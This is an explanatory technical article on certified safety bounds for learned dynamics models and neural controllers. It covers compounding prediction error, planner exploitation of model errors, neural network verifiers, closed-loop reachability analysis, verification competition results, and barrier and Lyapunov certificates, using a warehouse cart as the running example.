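# Certified safety bounds for learned dynamics models: what they guarantee and what they assume

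## Learned dynamics models and the parts of a safety certificate

A learned dynamics model, usually a neural network, predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers fit these models to recorded data when the physics is too complicated or too poorly known to write down. Robots and vehicles use the predictions to choose what to do. Researchers tend to call the model a world model when it is large or works from camera images, but that term has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with limited computing power. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, defines it by function, as a model that predicts what an action will do, where some decision depends on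 the prediction.

A safety certificate is a proved statement that a system relying on a learned dynamics model stays safe, either for every state in some region or with a stated probability. It comes with the proof or calculation and the assumptions the proof needs. Much of the difficulty comes from those assumptions and from how easily readers mistake a certificate about one thing for a certificate about another.

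### A cart, its model and its controller

Take a warehouse cart that drives toward a wall. Its state *x* consists of two numbers, the distance to the wall and the speed, and the action *u* is a braking command. The true system obeys

x′ = f(x, u),

where x′ is the state a tenth of a second later. Nobody knows *f* exactly, because it depends on the brakes, the tyres, the load and the floor. A network, written f̂ ("f-hat"), approximates it. Applied to its own output twenty times, the network predicts the cart's distance to the wall over the next two seconds for a given braking command. The model error is the difference between the two:

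e(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

This error varies with the state and the action. It may be tiny on dry concrete at walking pace and large on a wet ramp, so any single figure for it is a summary, such as an average or a maximum.

The controller picks the braking command. It is a rule u = π(x), which researchers in reinforcement learning call a policy. It may be a formula, another network, or a planner, which is a search procedure that tries many action sequences in the learned model and keeps the one with the best predicted result. The true system and its controller running together form the closed loop, x′ = f(x, π(x)), where *f* is the true dynamics, whatever model the controller uses. One run of the loop produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

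The designers specify in advance a safe set, which contains the states they count as acceptable. For the cart, these are all the states in which the distance to the wall is above zero. A trajectory is safe if all its states lie in the safe set. Being in the set at one moment does not guarantee this. A cart ten centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at two metres per second is still in the set, but no ordinary brake can stop it in time.

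### Why accuracy is not safety

Suppose a cart is two metres from a wall, moving towards it at two metres per second, and the controller commands a deceleration of 1.25 m/s². The network predicts that the cart will stop after 1.6 metres, 40 centimetres short of the wall. On a dry floor, it does. On a wet patch, the same command produces a deceleration of only 0.9 m/s², so the cart would need 2.2 metres to stop and hits the wall after about 1.5 seconds. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 runs are dry, with a final prediction error of one centimetre each, and ten are wet, with an error of 40 centimetres each. The average error is 1.4 centimetres, far smaller than the 40-centimetre clearance, but one run in a hundred still ends in a collision.

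*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using the example of a car turning left across traffic. The most likely future is an empty crossing, but whether accelerating is defensible may depend on an unlikely future in which there is a pedestrian behind a parked van. Training that rewards likelihood or visual realism can suppress that unlikely future.

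Errors also add up along a predicted trajectory, since each prediction becomes the input to the next. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let *L* be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch a small difference between two inputs in one step. If the prediction is already off by E at step *k*, the next step multiplies that by at most *L* and adds at most ε of fresh error:

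E(k+1) ≤ L·E(k) + ε.

Starting from a perfect measurement, the error after *H* steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)), or ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) when *L* differs from 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate. With the cart's error treated as a single length, ε at 1 cm and *H* at 20 steps, the total error stays under 9 cm if *L* is 0.9. It can reach 20 cm if *L* is 1.0 and 57 cm if *L* is 1.1, which is more than the whole clearance. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a method for planning safe motion, uses a bound of this type to set its safety margin. The bound helps only if ε is an upper limit on the one-step error everywhere the cart goes, and a test-set average does not establish that limit.

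*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a model that outputs the result of a whole action sequence at once. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a step-by-step model, which needs up to 16 passes to look two seconds ahead, with a model that makes the jump in one pass. The step-by-step model did better for horizons up to about one second but worse beyond one and a half seconds.

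A model that is more accurate over short horizons can be less accurate over long ones. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) compares models of a simulated four-legged robot, one trained on 8-step predictions and the other on 32-step predictions. The model trained on 8-step predictions had the lower error at 32 steps (0.274 against 0.314, in standard deviations of the data) but the higher error at 160 steps (0.458 against 0.429). In one rendered example, its predicted robot had collapsed by step 96, while the real trajectory continued.

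The planner makes the problem worse because it tends to select commands for which the model's errors are favourable. Suppose the cart should approach the wall quickly, so the planner looks for the gentlest braking that still leaves some predicted clearance. Of a hundred candidate commands, forty would actually hit the wall. The network correctly predicts a crash for most of the forty, and the planner rejects them. For a few, the network wrongly predicts clearance, and the planner favours these because they combine a fast approach with apparent safety. The errors may average zero over all hundred commands and still be badly biased for the one the cart carries out. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called this planner overfitting; it is now more commonly called model exploitation. A planner may also propose action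 sequences unlike anything in the training data, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out, and the model's errors are already large for such sequences.

How much this matters in practice varies a good deal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested publicly released world models with a standard planner. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats the cycle 30 times. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall, and the researchers executed the current plan after every cycle. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 cycles and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that at least one cycle's plan had solved.

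They traced the fault to the training data, in which the stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as the images did. The model had learned this contradiction with a normal validation loss, and the planner's search exposed it. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Replanning during the run can repair much of the damage. On the door task, where the standard protocol also stops each search after ten cycles, success was 88 per cent by the second plan.

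*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies systems with finitely many states and actions, and calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that if the available policies can vary continuously in every direction, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it rates all policies equal or reproduces the true ranking in full. Some of these reversals will be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead one can plan before a reversal larger than a tolerance τ becomes possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest gap between true and modelled next-state probabilities, planning fewer than √(τ/δ) steps ahead rules out such a reversal. For a tolerance of 1, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 extends this limit from about ten steps to about a hundred.

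### The five parts of a certificate

A safety certificate has to contain more than a good error figure. Wang and colleagues ask that every strong safety claim include its object, operating domain, assumptions, horizon, any adversary, the level of outcome it reaches and the failures that remain. The five most useful parts for comparing certificates are the object, the property, the range, the time horizon and the premises.

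The object of a certificate is what its statement is about, which may be the learned model, the controller, the closed loop, or an interface such as the point where commands pass from the controller to the brakes. The most serious mistake here is to confuse the model with the closed loop. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards. Its planner imposed a safety constraint on each of the next ten predicted steps, and labelled a plan "certified" when the optimisation had converged and the predicted states met the constraint. On the easier of two tasks, with no extra safety margin, 97 per cent of planning steps were labelled certified, but 57 per cent of the 30 episodes ended in a violation.

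The label was accurate, since it described plans inside the model, as Younger states explicitly. A margin of half a metre cut the violations to 7 per cent. The constraint was also useful as a warning. With margins of ten centimetres or more, at least 93 per cent of violations followed a plan that had already failed the constraint in the model. The planner had no backup controller to hand over to when a plan failed.

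The property is the claim that the certificate makes about its object, and it has to concern the quantity that causes the harm. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a small system where this is impossible. The state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but the network's encoder, which compresses the sensor data, keeps only x₁. The first coordinate stays constant, while the second grows exponentially from any positive start. The true safety level is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ for some positive constant ℓ, and harm occurs wherever *h* is below zero. If both coordinates start at zero, *h* stays at 1, but if x₂ starts even slightly above zero, *h* falls without limit. The encoder's output is identical in the two runs and the model predicts it perfectly, so the measured model error is zero even as the second run becomes unsafe. No function of x₁ can certify this system,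 and no monitor restricted to x₁ and the commands can detect the failure. On the cart, x₂ might be the tilt of a load that slowly tips where no sensor can detect it.

A certificate's range is how many cases it covers. It may cover every state in a region, hold in 95 per cent of runs, or limit only an average. If a warehouse caps expected damage at €10 per run, the cap still allows a €1,000 crash once every hundred runs on average. Wang and colleagues warn that a theorem about expected cost, or about the probability of a violation, does not guarantee that no run will contain a violation.

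The time horizon is easy to overlook. A cart can satisfy a two-second guarantee and still be rolling towards the wall at half a metre per second, 30 centimetres away, when the two seconds end. Without further braking, it will hit the wall 0.6 seconds later.

Everything else is a premise: that the sensors report the true distance, that the model error stays under some bound, and that the floor resembles the floors in the data. Ma and colleagues argue that safety conclusions should stay conditional on such assumptions, and that someone should check at run time whether the critical ones still hold. They add that better-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a model's inability to represent a hazard.

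### Three claims about the cart

Here are three sentences that a supplier might print under the heading "certified safe".

1. For every starting distance from one to five metres and every speed up to two metres per second, the network predicts that full braking keeps the distance above zero for two seconds.
2. In 95 per cent of runs, the network's predicted distance stays within 20 centimetres of the true distance for two seconds.
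3. Whenever a proposed command would bring the predicted distance below 30 centimetres within two seconds, a shield replaces it with full braking.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a region. Conformal prediction computes a bound from held-out runs. A shield checks each proposed action before the system carries it out.

| | Claim 1: proof about the network | Claim 2: error bound | Claim 3: shield |
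|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The learned model | The learned model compared with the true system | The interface between controller and brakes |
| Property | Predicted distance stays above zero | Prediction and truth differ by at most 20 cm | No command that fails the check reaches the brakes |
| Range | Every state in the region, under full braking | 95 per cent of runs | Every command that passes through the shield |
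| Horizon | Two seconds | Two seconds | Each decision, with a two-second look ahead |
| Premises | The verifier is sound; the cart runs the same network | New runs resemble the held-out ones | Every command goes through the shield; the shield works as designed |

Each claim can be true even if the cart hits the wall. If the wet patch cuts full braking from 2.5 to 1.8 m/s², a cart travelling at 2 m/s one metre from the wall needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it crashes, but the proof about the network is still valid. The error bound also holds for a controller that never brakes, because the network predicts the crash to within 20 centimetres without preventing it. On the wet patch, the predicted clearance may be 40 centimetres too large, so a command that causes a collision can pass the shield's check.

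The second and third claims support each other. If the prediction is off by at most 20 centimetres and the shield requires 30, a command that passes the check leaves at least 10 centimetres of real clearance for the next two seconds. This bound applies to the closed loop, but only for commands that pass. The shield replaces the others with full braking, and the cart may still crash while braking. The 95 per cent figure does not automatically apply with the shield on, because it came from runs without the shield, and a cart that brakes at different moments will visit different states.

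## Proving a bound for every state in a region: verification of neural controllers

The first claim about the cart covers infinitely many starting states, so testing alone cannot establish it. A verifier instead takes a whole set of inputs and computes an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from that set. If the interval contains no unsafe values, the network cannot produce an unsafe output from any input in the set.

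### Bounding a small network

ReLU, the most common nonlinear building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with two of them,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where *x* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be a braking command that rises with *x* and then levels off: *y* equals *x* up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 from there on. The true range of *y* is therefore [0, 0.5].

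Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes the range of each operation from the ranges of its inputs. The first term lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so their difference lies in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0], or [−0.5, 1]. This interval is sound but three times as wide as the true range, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*. An output of −0.5 would need the first term to be 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, and the second to be 0.5, which happens only at *x* = 1.

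Linear bounds keep *x* in the calculation. On [0, 1] the first term is simply *x*. The input of the second term, z = x − 0.5, runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the graph of ReLU(z) has a kink, and the verifier traps it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5(z + 0.5) = 0.5x. The lower line passes through the kink with some slope α, which gives ReLU(z) ≥ αz = α(x − 0.5). Any α from 0 to 1 is valid. Putting both lines into the formula for *y* yields

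x − 0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

The left side is 0.5x, which never falls below 0. The right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0, the upper bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1, it is 0.5, and the bounds match the exact range, [0, 0.5].

Splitting the box at 0.5 also works. On the left half the second term is zero, so y = x. On the right half both terms are straight lines, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Linear bounds are exact on each half, whatever the slope. Interval arithmetic gains less from the split, because on the right half it still subtracts [0, 0.5] from [0.5, 1] and returns [0, 1]. It needs many narrow pieces to come close to the true range.

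### How alpha-beta-CROWN works

The strongest current verifiers, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, combine linear bounds with splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this verifier in control. The user writes the property as F(x) > 0 for all *x* in a box, where *F* may combine several networks with ordinary arithmetic. For the small network above, the property "*y* stays below 0.6" becomes F(x) > 0 with F(x) = 0.6 − y.

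The program first looks for a counterexample. It follows the gradient of *F* downhill from many starting points, staying inside the box, and stops if it finds a point where the property fails. For example, if the property is that *y* stays below 0.4, it might stop at x = 0.45.

If the search finds nothing, the program computes linear bounds, working backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it, until it reaches a linear function a·x + b that lies below *F* everywhere in the box. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, so this minimum is easy to compute. The lines for a neuron depend on the range of that neuron's input, which the program finds beforehand with the same procedure. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

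The "alpha" in the name stands for the slopes, which the program adjusts by gradient steps to raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so stopping this optimisation early makes the bound looser but leaves it sound.

If the bound is still too loose for the proof, the program uses branch and bound. It splits the box in two, bounds *F* on each half, discards any half on which the proof succeeds and splits the others again. A common rule is to split along the input whose coefficient in a·x + b, multiplied by the box's width along that input, is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

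The program can also split on a neuron, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In a deep network, the inputs in each case don't form a box, so the linear bounds alone would not account for the condition on z. The "beta" is a multiplier β ≥ 0 that adds this condition to the bound. Where z ≥ 0, *F* is at least *F* − βz, so a lower bound on *F* − βz over the whole box is also a lower bound on *F* in that case. The program then tunes β along with the slopes.

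A verifier returns one of three answers. "Verified" means that it proved the property for every piece of the region, and "falsified" comes with a specific input that breaks the property. "Unknown" means that it ran out of time before reaching either result, so it isn't evidence for or against the property.

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives an idea of what this method can do. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, alpha-beta-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from it, against 94 from the tool in fourth place. (Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a network in use rounds its results.)

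The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One of the competition's networks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the problems for it involve only small regions around known inputs, defined by changes to the pixels of particular images. Even problems of this kind can be hard. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. A controller needs a proof over a whole region of states, and the competition's set of problems that cover an entire bounded state space has only two to six state variables.

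### From the controller to the closed loop

Bounding the braking command does not yet show where the cart will go. For that, a verifier has to follow the closed loop, and it does so by reachability analysis:

1. It starts with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. It bounds the commands that the controller can give anywhere in the box.
3. It passes the states and commands through the system's equations and encloses the results in a new box.
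4. It compares the new box with the unsafe states and repeats the procedure from there.

If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach any state in the overlap. To show that the system is unsafe, the tool must find a real trajectory that reaches an unsafe state.

The boxes tend to grow with the horizon even when the true system settles. Suppose *x* is the cart's deviation from its target speed, and the controller removes half of it at each step, so u = −0.5x and the next deviation is x′ = x + u = 0.5x. Starting from [0, 1], the true range after one step is [0, 0.5]. A tool that keeps only separate ranges adds [0, 1] for *x* to [−0.5, 0] for *u* and gets [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. After ten steps the true range is about 0.001 wide and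 the box about 58. As in the small network, the box is too wide because the tool ignores that two quantities depend on the same state.

Rotation causes a second kind of growth, known as wrapping. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. Eight such turns return the square to its original position, but if the tool replaces the region with a new upright box after every turn, the last box has sides 16 times as long as the original square's.

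Tools can reduce both effects. They can carry linear bounds in the starting state across several steps, use slanted shapes instead of upright boxes, or split the starting box and follow each piece separately. None of these removes the problem for long horizons. Carrying the bounds through *k* steps means analysing one network made of *k* copies of the loop. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, note that the bounds loosen as this network gets deeper unless the tool does more splitting.

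*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) measured the growth for a simulated four-rotor drone by comparing the volume of the computed reachable set with the volume covered by densely sampled trajectories. For a learned model that moves in discrete steps, the median ratio rose from 1.3 at the basic horizon to 1.9 at five times that horizon. For a neural controller acting on continuous motion, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42 per cent of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces cut the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent.

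### Exact methods and their cost

Some verifiers avoid loose bounds by encoding the network exactly. A satisfiability (SMT) solver receives the network's equations together with the negation of the property, and if no input satisfies both, the property holds. A mixed-integer solver represents each ReLU with a variable *d* that must be 0 or 1. If the input *z* lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number *v*, the output *r* has to satisfy

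r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ v·d, r ≤ z − ℓ(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces r = z, and setting d = 0 forces r = 0, which are the two halves of the ReLU. The drawback is that 30 neurons whose inputs can take either sign give up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, settings of the variables, although a good solver rules out most of them in groups. The encoding also needs functions made of straight pieces. If the system's equations contain a sine, the solver has to enclose the sine between such pieces, and its answer is then exact only for the enclosure.

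Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared the two approaches on discrete-time versions of standard control problems. Their tool, CLIPPER, runs branch and bound over the whole loop, splitting both the controller's neurons and the states at intermediate steps. It certified a cruise controller in 0.5 seconds, while two mixed-integer tools took 12 and 111 seconds. For a simple wheeled robot, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the other two took 66 minutes and four and a half hours. The mixed-integer tools could handle only four of the 12 problems, mostly because the other controllers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

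CLIPPER's speed came with looser sets on some problems. It reports boxes aligned with the axes. The tool CORA, which uses slanted shapes, did better on the wheeled robot and two navigation problems, where the set of states turns as the robot does. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason. CORA certified the wheeled robot in 13 seconds.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

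ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural-network controllers, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The systems have between two and 12 continuous state variables, and the time horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds. In every benchmark, people wrote the system's equations by hand, and only the controller is a neural network.

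The table gives a selection of the results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, analysed a slightly different loop.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 10 s | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
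| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | disproved, 6.8 s | disproved, 6.1 s | disproved, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

Ten of the 12 benchmarks were settled by at least one tool, though VerticalCAS only in a simplified form. Much of the work was in splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting box into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for starting positions within 4 millimetres of nominal along each axis, instead of the benchmark's 40 centimetres, and with the range of starting speeds reduced by the same factor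 of 100.

The two navigation rows show how much the training method can speed up verification. Both controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle, but the second learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA proved it safe about 180 times as fast as the first.

Nobody verified the docking benchmark for the full set of starting states. Its speed limit depends on the distance between the two spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear condition. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct. The other unsolved benchmark is a cart that balances a pole and updates its command every 0.02 seconds, so the controller runs 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only for a starting box with 40 per cent of the original width in each dimension.

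A car with its cruise control set to 30 metres per second follows another car. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Every tenth of a second it outputs an acceleration command, which the car's acceleration follows with a short lag.

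The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead of the following car and is slightly faster. It then brakes at about 2 m/s², slowing from 32 to about 23 metres per second within five seconds. The distance must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which is about 52 metres at the start. The tools compute upper and lower bounds for the actual and the required distance over 50 control steps and check that the two ranges never overlap. All four tools proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in the box but only this manoeuvre by the lead car, so it does not cover an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

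The VerticalCAS benchmark uses an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives the pilot an instruction every second, such as "do not climb" or "strengthen descent". There are nine possible instructions and nine networks, one for each previous instruction. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. It takes the relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally, and scores each possible next instruction. The system issues the instruction with the highest score.

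At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, the two are 25 seconds from meeting, and the pilot is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten steps. At a constant rate of descent, the gap would shrink to 100 feet in 1 to 1.7 seconds, so the system has to react almost at once.

The full property must hold however the pilot responds, and most instructions leave the pilot a choice of three accelerations. Because the tools could not handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers allowed two fixed rules, under which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the first rule, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. Only CORA and CROWN-Reach were run under the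 second rule, and only the slowest descent was safe. Every run took less than half a second.

A violation under either rule is a violation by a pilot who obeyed the system, so the three faster descents also fail the full property. The proofs for the slowest descent do not extend to the full property. Three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences, and picking the closest approach at every step may not produce the worst one, since each choice also changes the instructions that follow. The property is also stricter than avoiding a near collision. The benchmark counts a near collision only when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally as well, and after ten seconds they are still 15 seconds from meeting.

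### When the dynamics are also a network

A verifier can combine a learned dynamics model and the controller into one function that maps the current state to the next, then bound that function as it would any other network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark with a network that imitates the motion of a quadrotor in a vertical plane, although the property there is a Lyapunov condition for stability, not a bound on a finite run.

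Wu and colleagues used finite-horizon proofs to train controllers. They assume that the system's transition function is a known ReLU network. They first train the controller to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on up to *K* steps. At each stage, the verifier returns the parts of the starting region that it could not prove safe, and the training loss penalises any overlap between the reachable sets computed from those parts and the unsafe states. Training also reuses stored near-failures from earlier stages to keep the controller safe over the steps already covered. If no single controller works everywhere, the method keeps the current one for the starting states that have a proof and trains another for the rest. In tests on simulated driving and drone flight, the verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods.

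Shen and Chou made the computation fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Their planner samples many action sequences, computes a reachable set for each under the learned model, and penalises sequences whose sets touch a forbidden area. It ran at about ten plans a second on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. They also added the width of the reachable sets to the training loss, which made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly. Shen and Chou state that the guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics.

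### What the proof is about

Every proof in this section applies only to the equations or network given to the verifier, and a small change in them can reverse the result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a pendulum must swing into a certain range within half a second and stay there until one second has passed. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does, for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A controller with the same weights fails in immrax, which treats the command as changing continuously. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the pendulum's continuous motion with discrete steps, also list the property as violated for those weights.

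A proof about a learned model transfers to the true system if it covers the model error. Suppose the true next state differs from the predicted one by at most ε in each coordinate. The verifier can then widen the box by ε on every side after each step. If the true state is inside the box at one step, it is inside the widened box at the next, and so on to the end of the horizon. In the example where the controller halves the deviation at each step, the widened ranges converge to [−2ε, 2ε]. If the loop amplifies differences between states, the errors compound as they did in the cart's predictions, and the proof may fail even for a small ε.

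To allow for the wet floor, the verifier has to cover every deceleration of the cart from 1.8 to 2.5 m/s². It could then prove the first claim only for starting distances above about 1.1 metres.

The verifier has access only to the model, so it cannot supply ε, which has to hold everywhere in the boxes. Shen and Chou suggest estimating ε from data with conformal prediction and adding it to the reachable sets, but doing so replaces a bound for every state with one that holds with a stated probability.

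## Barrier and Lyapunov functions: safety without a time limit

Reachability analysis follows a system step by step, so its boxes tend to grow and its guarantee ends with the last step. A barrier function avoids both problems by replacing the long calculation with an inequality about a single moment. If the inequality holds throughout a set of states, a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

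### A barrier function for the cart

In continuous time, f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes instead of the next state. A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 must all lie in the safe set, and the controller π must satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −γh(x)

for some constant γ > 0. The gradient ∇h lists the slopes of *h* along each state variable, so the left side is the rate at which *h* changes as the system moves. The value of *h* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

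The proof takes two lines. Let h(t) be the value of *h* at time *t* along a trajectory and ḣ(t) its rate of change. The condition then reads ḣ + γh ≥ 0, so

d/dt [exp(γt)·h(t)] = exp(γt)·(ḣ(t) + γh(t)) ≥ 0.

The quantity in square brackets never decreases, so h(t) ≥ exp(−γt)·h(0). If *h* starts at or above zero, it stays there however long the system runs, which makes the set h ≥ 0 invariant. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, require the inequality to hold on an open region that contains the whole set, so that no trajectory can cross the set's boundary. They also assume that the set is closed and bounded and that the controller's output varies continuously with the state.

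For the cart, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *u* the deceleration, which can reach 2.5 m/s² on a dry floor. An emergency stop then takes v²/5 metres. With ten centimetres of clearance, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − 0.1 − v²/5,

the distance to spare if the cart brakes fully from now on. It changes at the rate −v + 0.4vu, so the barrier condition becomes u ≥ 2.5(1 − γh/v). With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the cart need not brake at all 2.9 metres from the wall. At 2.1 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.9 metres it must brake fully.

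The distance alone, h = d − 0.1, would not work because it shrinks at the rate *v* however hard the cart is braking, so the condition fails for any moving cart close enough to the wall. A control barrier function is one for which some permitted action satisfies the condition at every state, and finding such a function is much of the difficulty.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

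A Lyapunov function *V* proves something stronger, namely that the system settles at a particular resting state x*, its equilibrium. The function is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks along every trajectory. If the closed loop moves in discrete steps, x′ = g(x), the condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. For the controller that halves the cart's deviation from its target speed at each step, V = x² works. The next value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so *V* falls by three quarters at each step, and this one calculation covers all future steps.

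The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x*. A certificate usually covers only part of it. Verifiers work on boxes, so Li and colleagues choose a box B around x* and a threshold ρ, and certify the states in B with V(x) < ρ. For every state x in B, the verifier must establish either that V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts x outside the certified set, or that V shrinks as required and the next state g(x) is still in B.

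The proof fails without the clause about the next state. Suppose that V = x₁² + 4x₂², that ρ is 4, and that the box allows both coordinates to run from −1 to 1. At the state (0, 0.9), V is 3.24. If the system jumps from there to (1.5, 0), V falls to 2.25, so the shrinking condition holds. But the new state is outside the box, where nobody has checked that condition, so the next jump could take the system to (3, 0), and later jumps could take it further without limit. Lowering ρ to 1 would also solve the problem here, because every state with V < 1 lies inside the box, but it would shrink the certified area by more than half.

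In continuous time the system can leave the box only by crossing its surface, so the verifier checks that the motion never points outwards on any part of the surface where *V* is at or below the threshold. It also leaves out a small neighbourhood of x*, where *V* and its rate of change are both so close to zero that it is hard to verify their signs. Li and colleagues therefore prove that every trajectory enters this neighbourhood in finite time and stays there.

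If all states with V < ρ are safe and inside the verified region, the Lyapunov function V gives a barrier function, ρ − V. Not every barrier function gives a Lyapunov function, because a barrier function does not require the system to settle anywhere. Barrier functions therefore suit a system that keeps moving, such as a cart that drives around a warehouse all day.

### Training a neural certificate

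Engineers have traditionally built Lyapunov functions by hand, often from a formula for the system's energy. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the newer approach, which uses a neural network as the certificate. Training on sampled states produces a candidate, and a solver with access to the full model then has to prove that the candidate meets the certificate's conditions at every state.

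The usual procedure is counterexample-guided training. Suppose the cart's designers don't know the formula for the stopping distance, and training on a few hundred states gives them the candidate d − 0.1 − 0.1v². A verifier or a gradient search looks for a state where the barrier condition fails even under full braking. It might find the cart half a metre from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. The candidate is zero there and falling at 1 m/s, and the real cart would need 0.8 metres to stop. The designers add this state to the training data, retrain and search again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain.

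Only this last step makes the certificate valid. If the loop never ends, it produces no certificate, but the system may still be safe.

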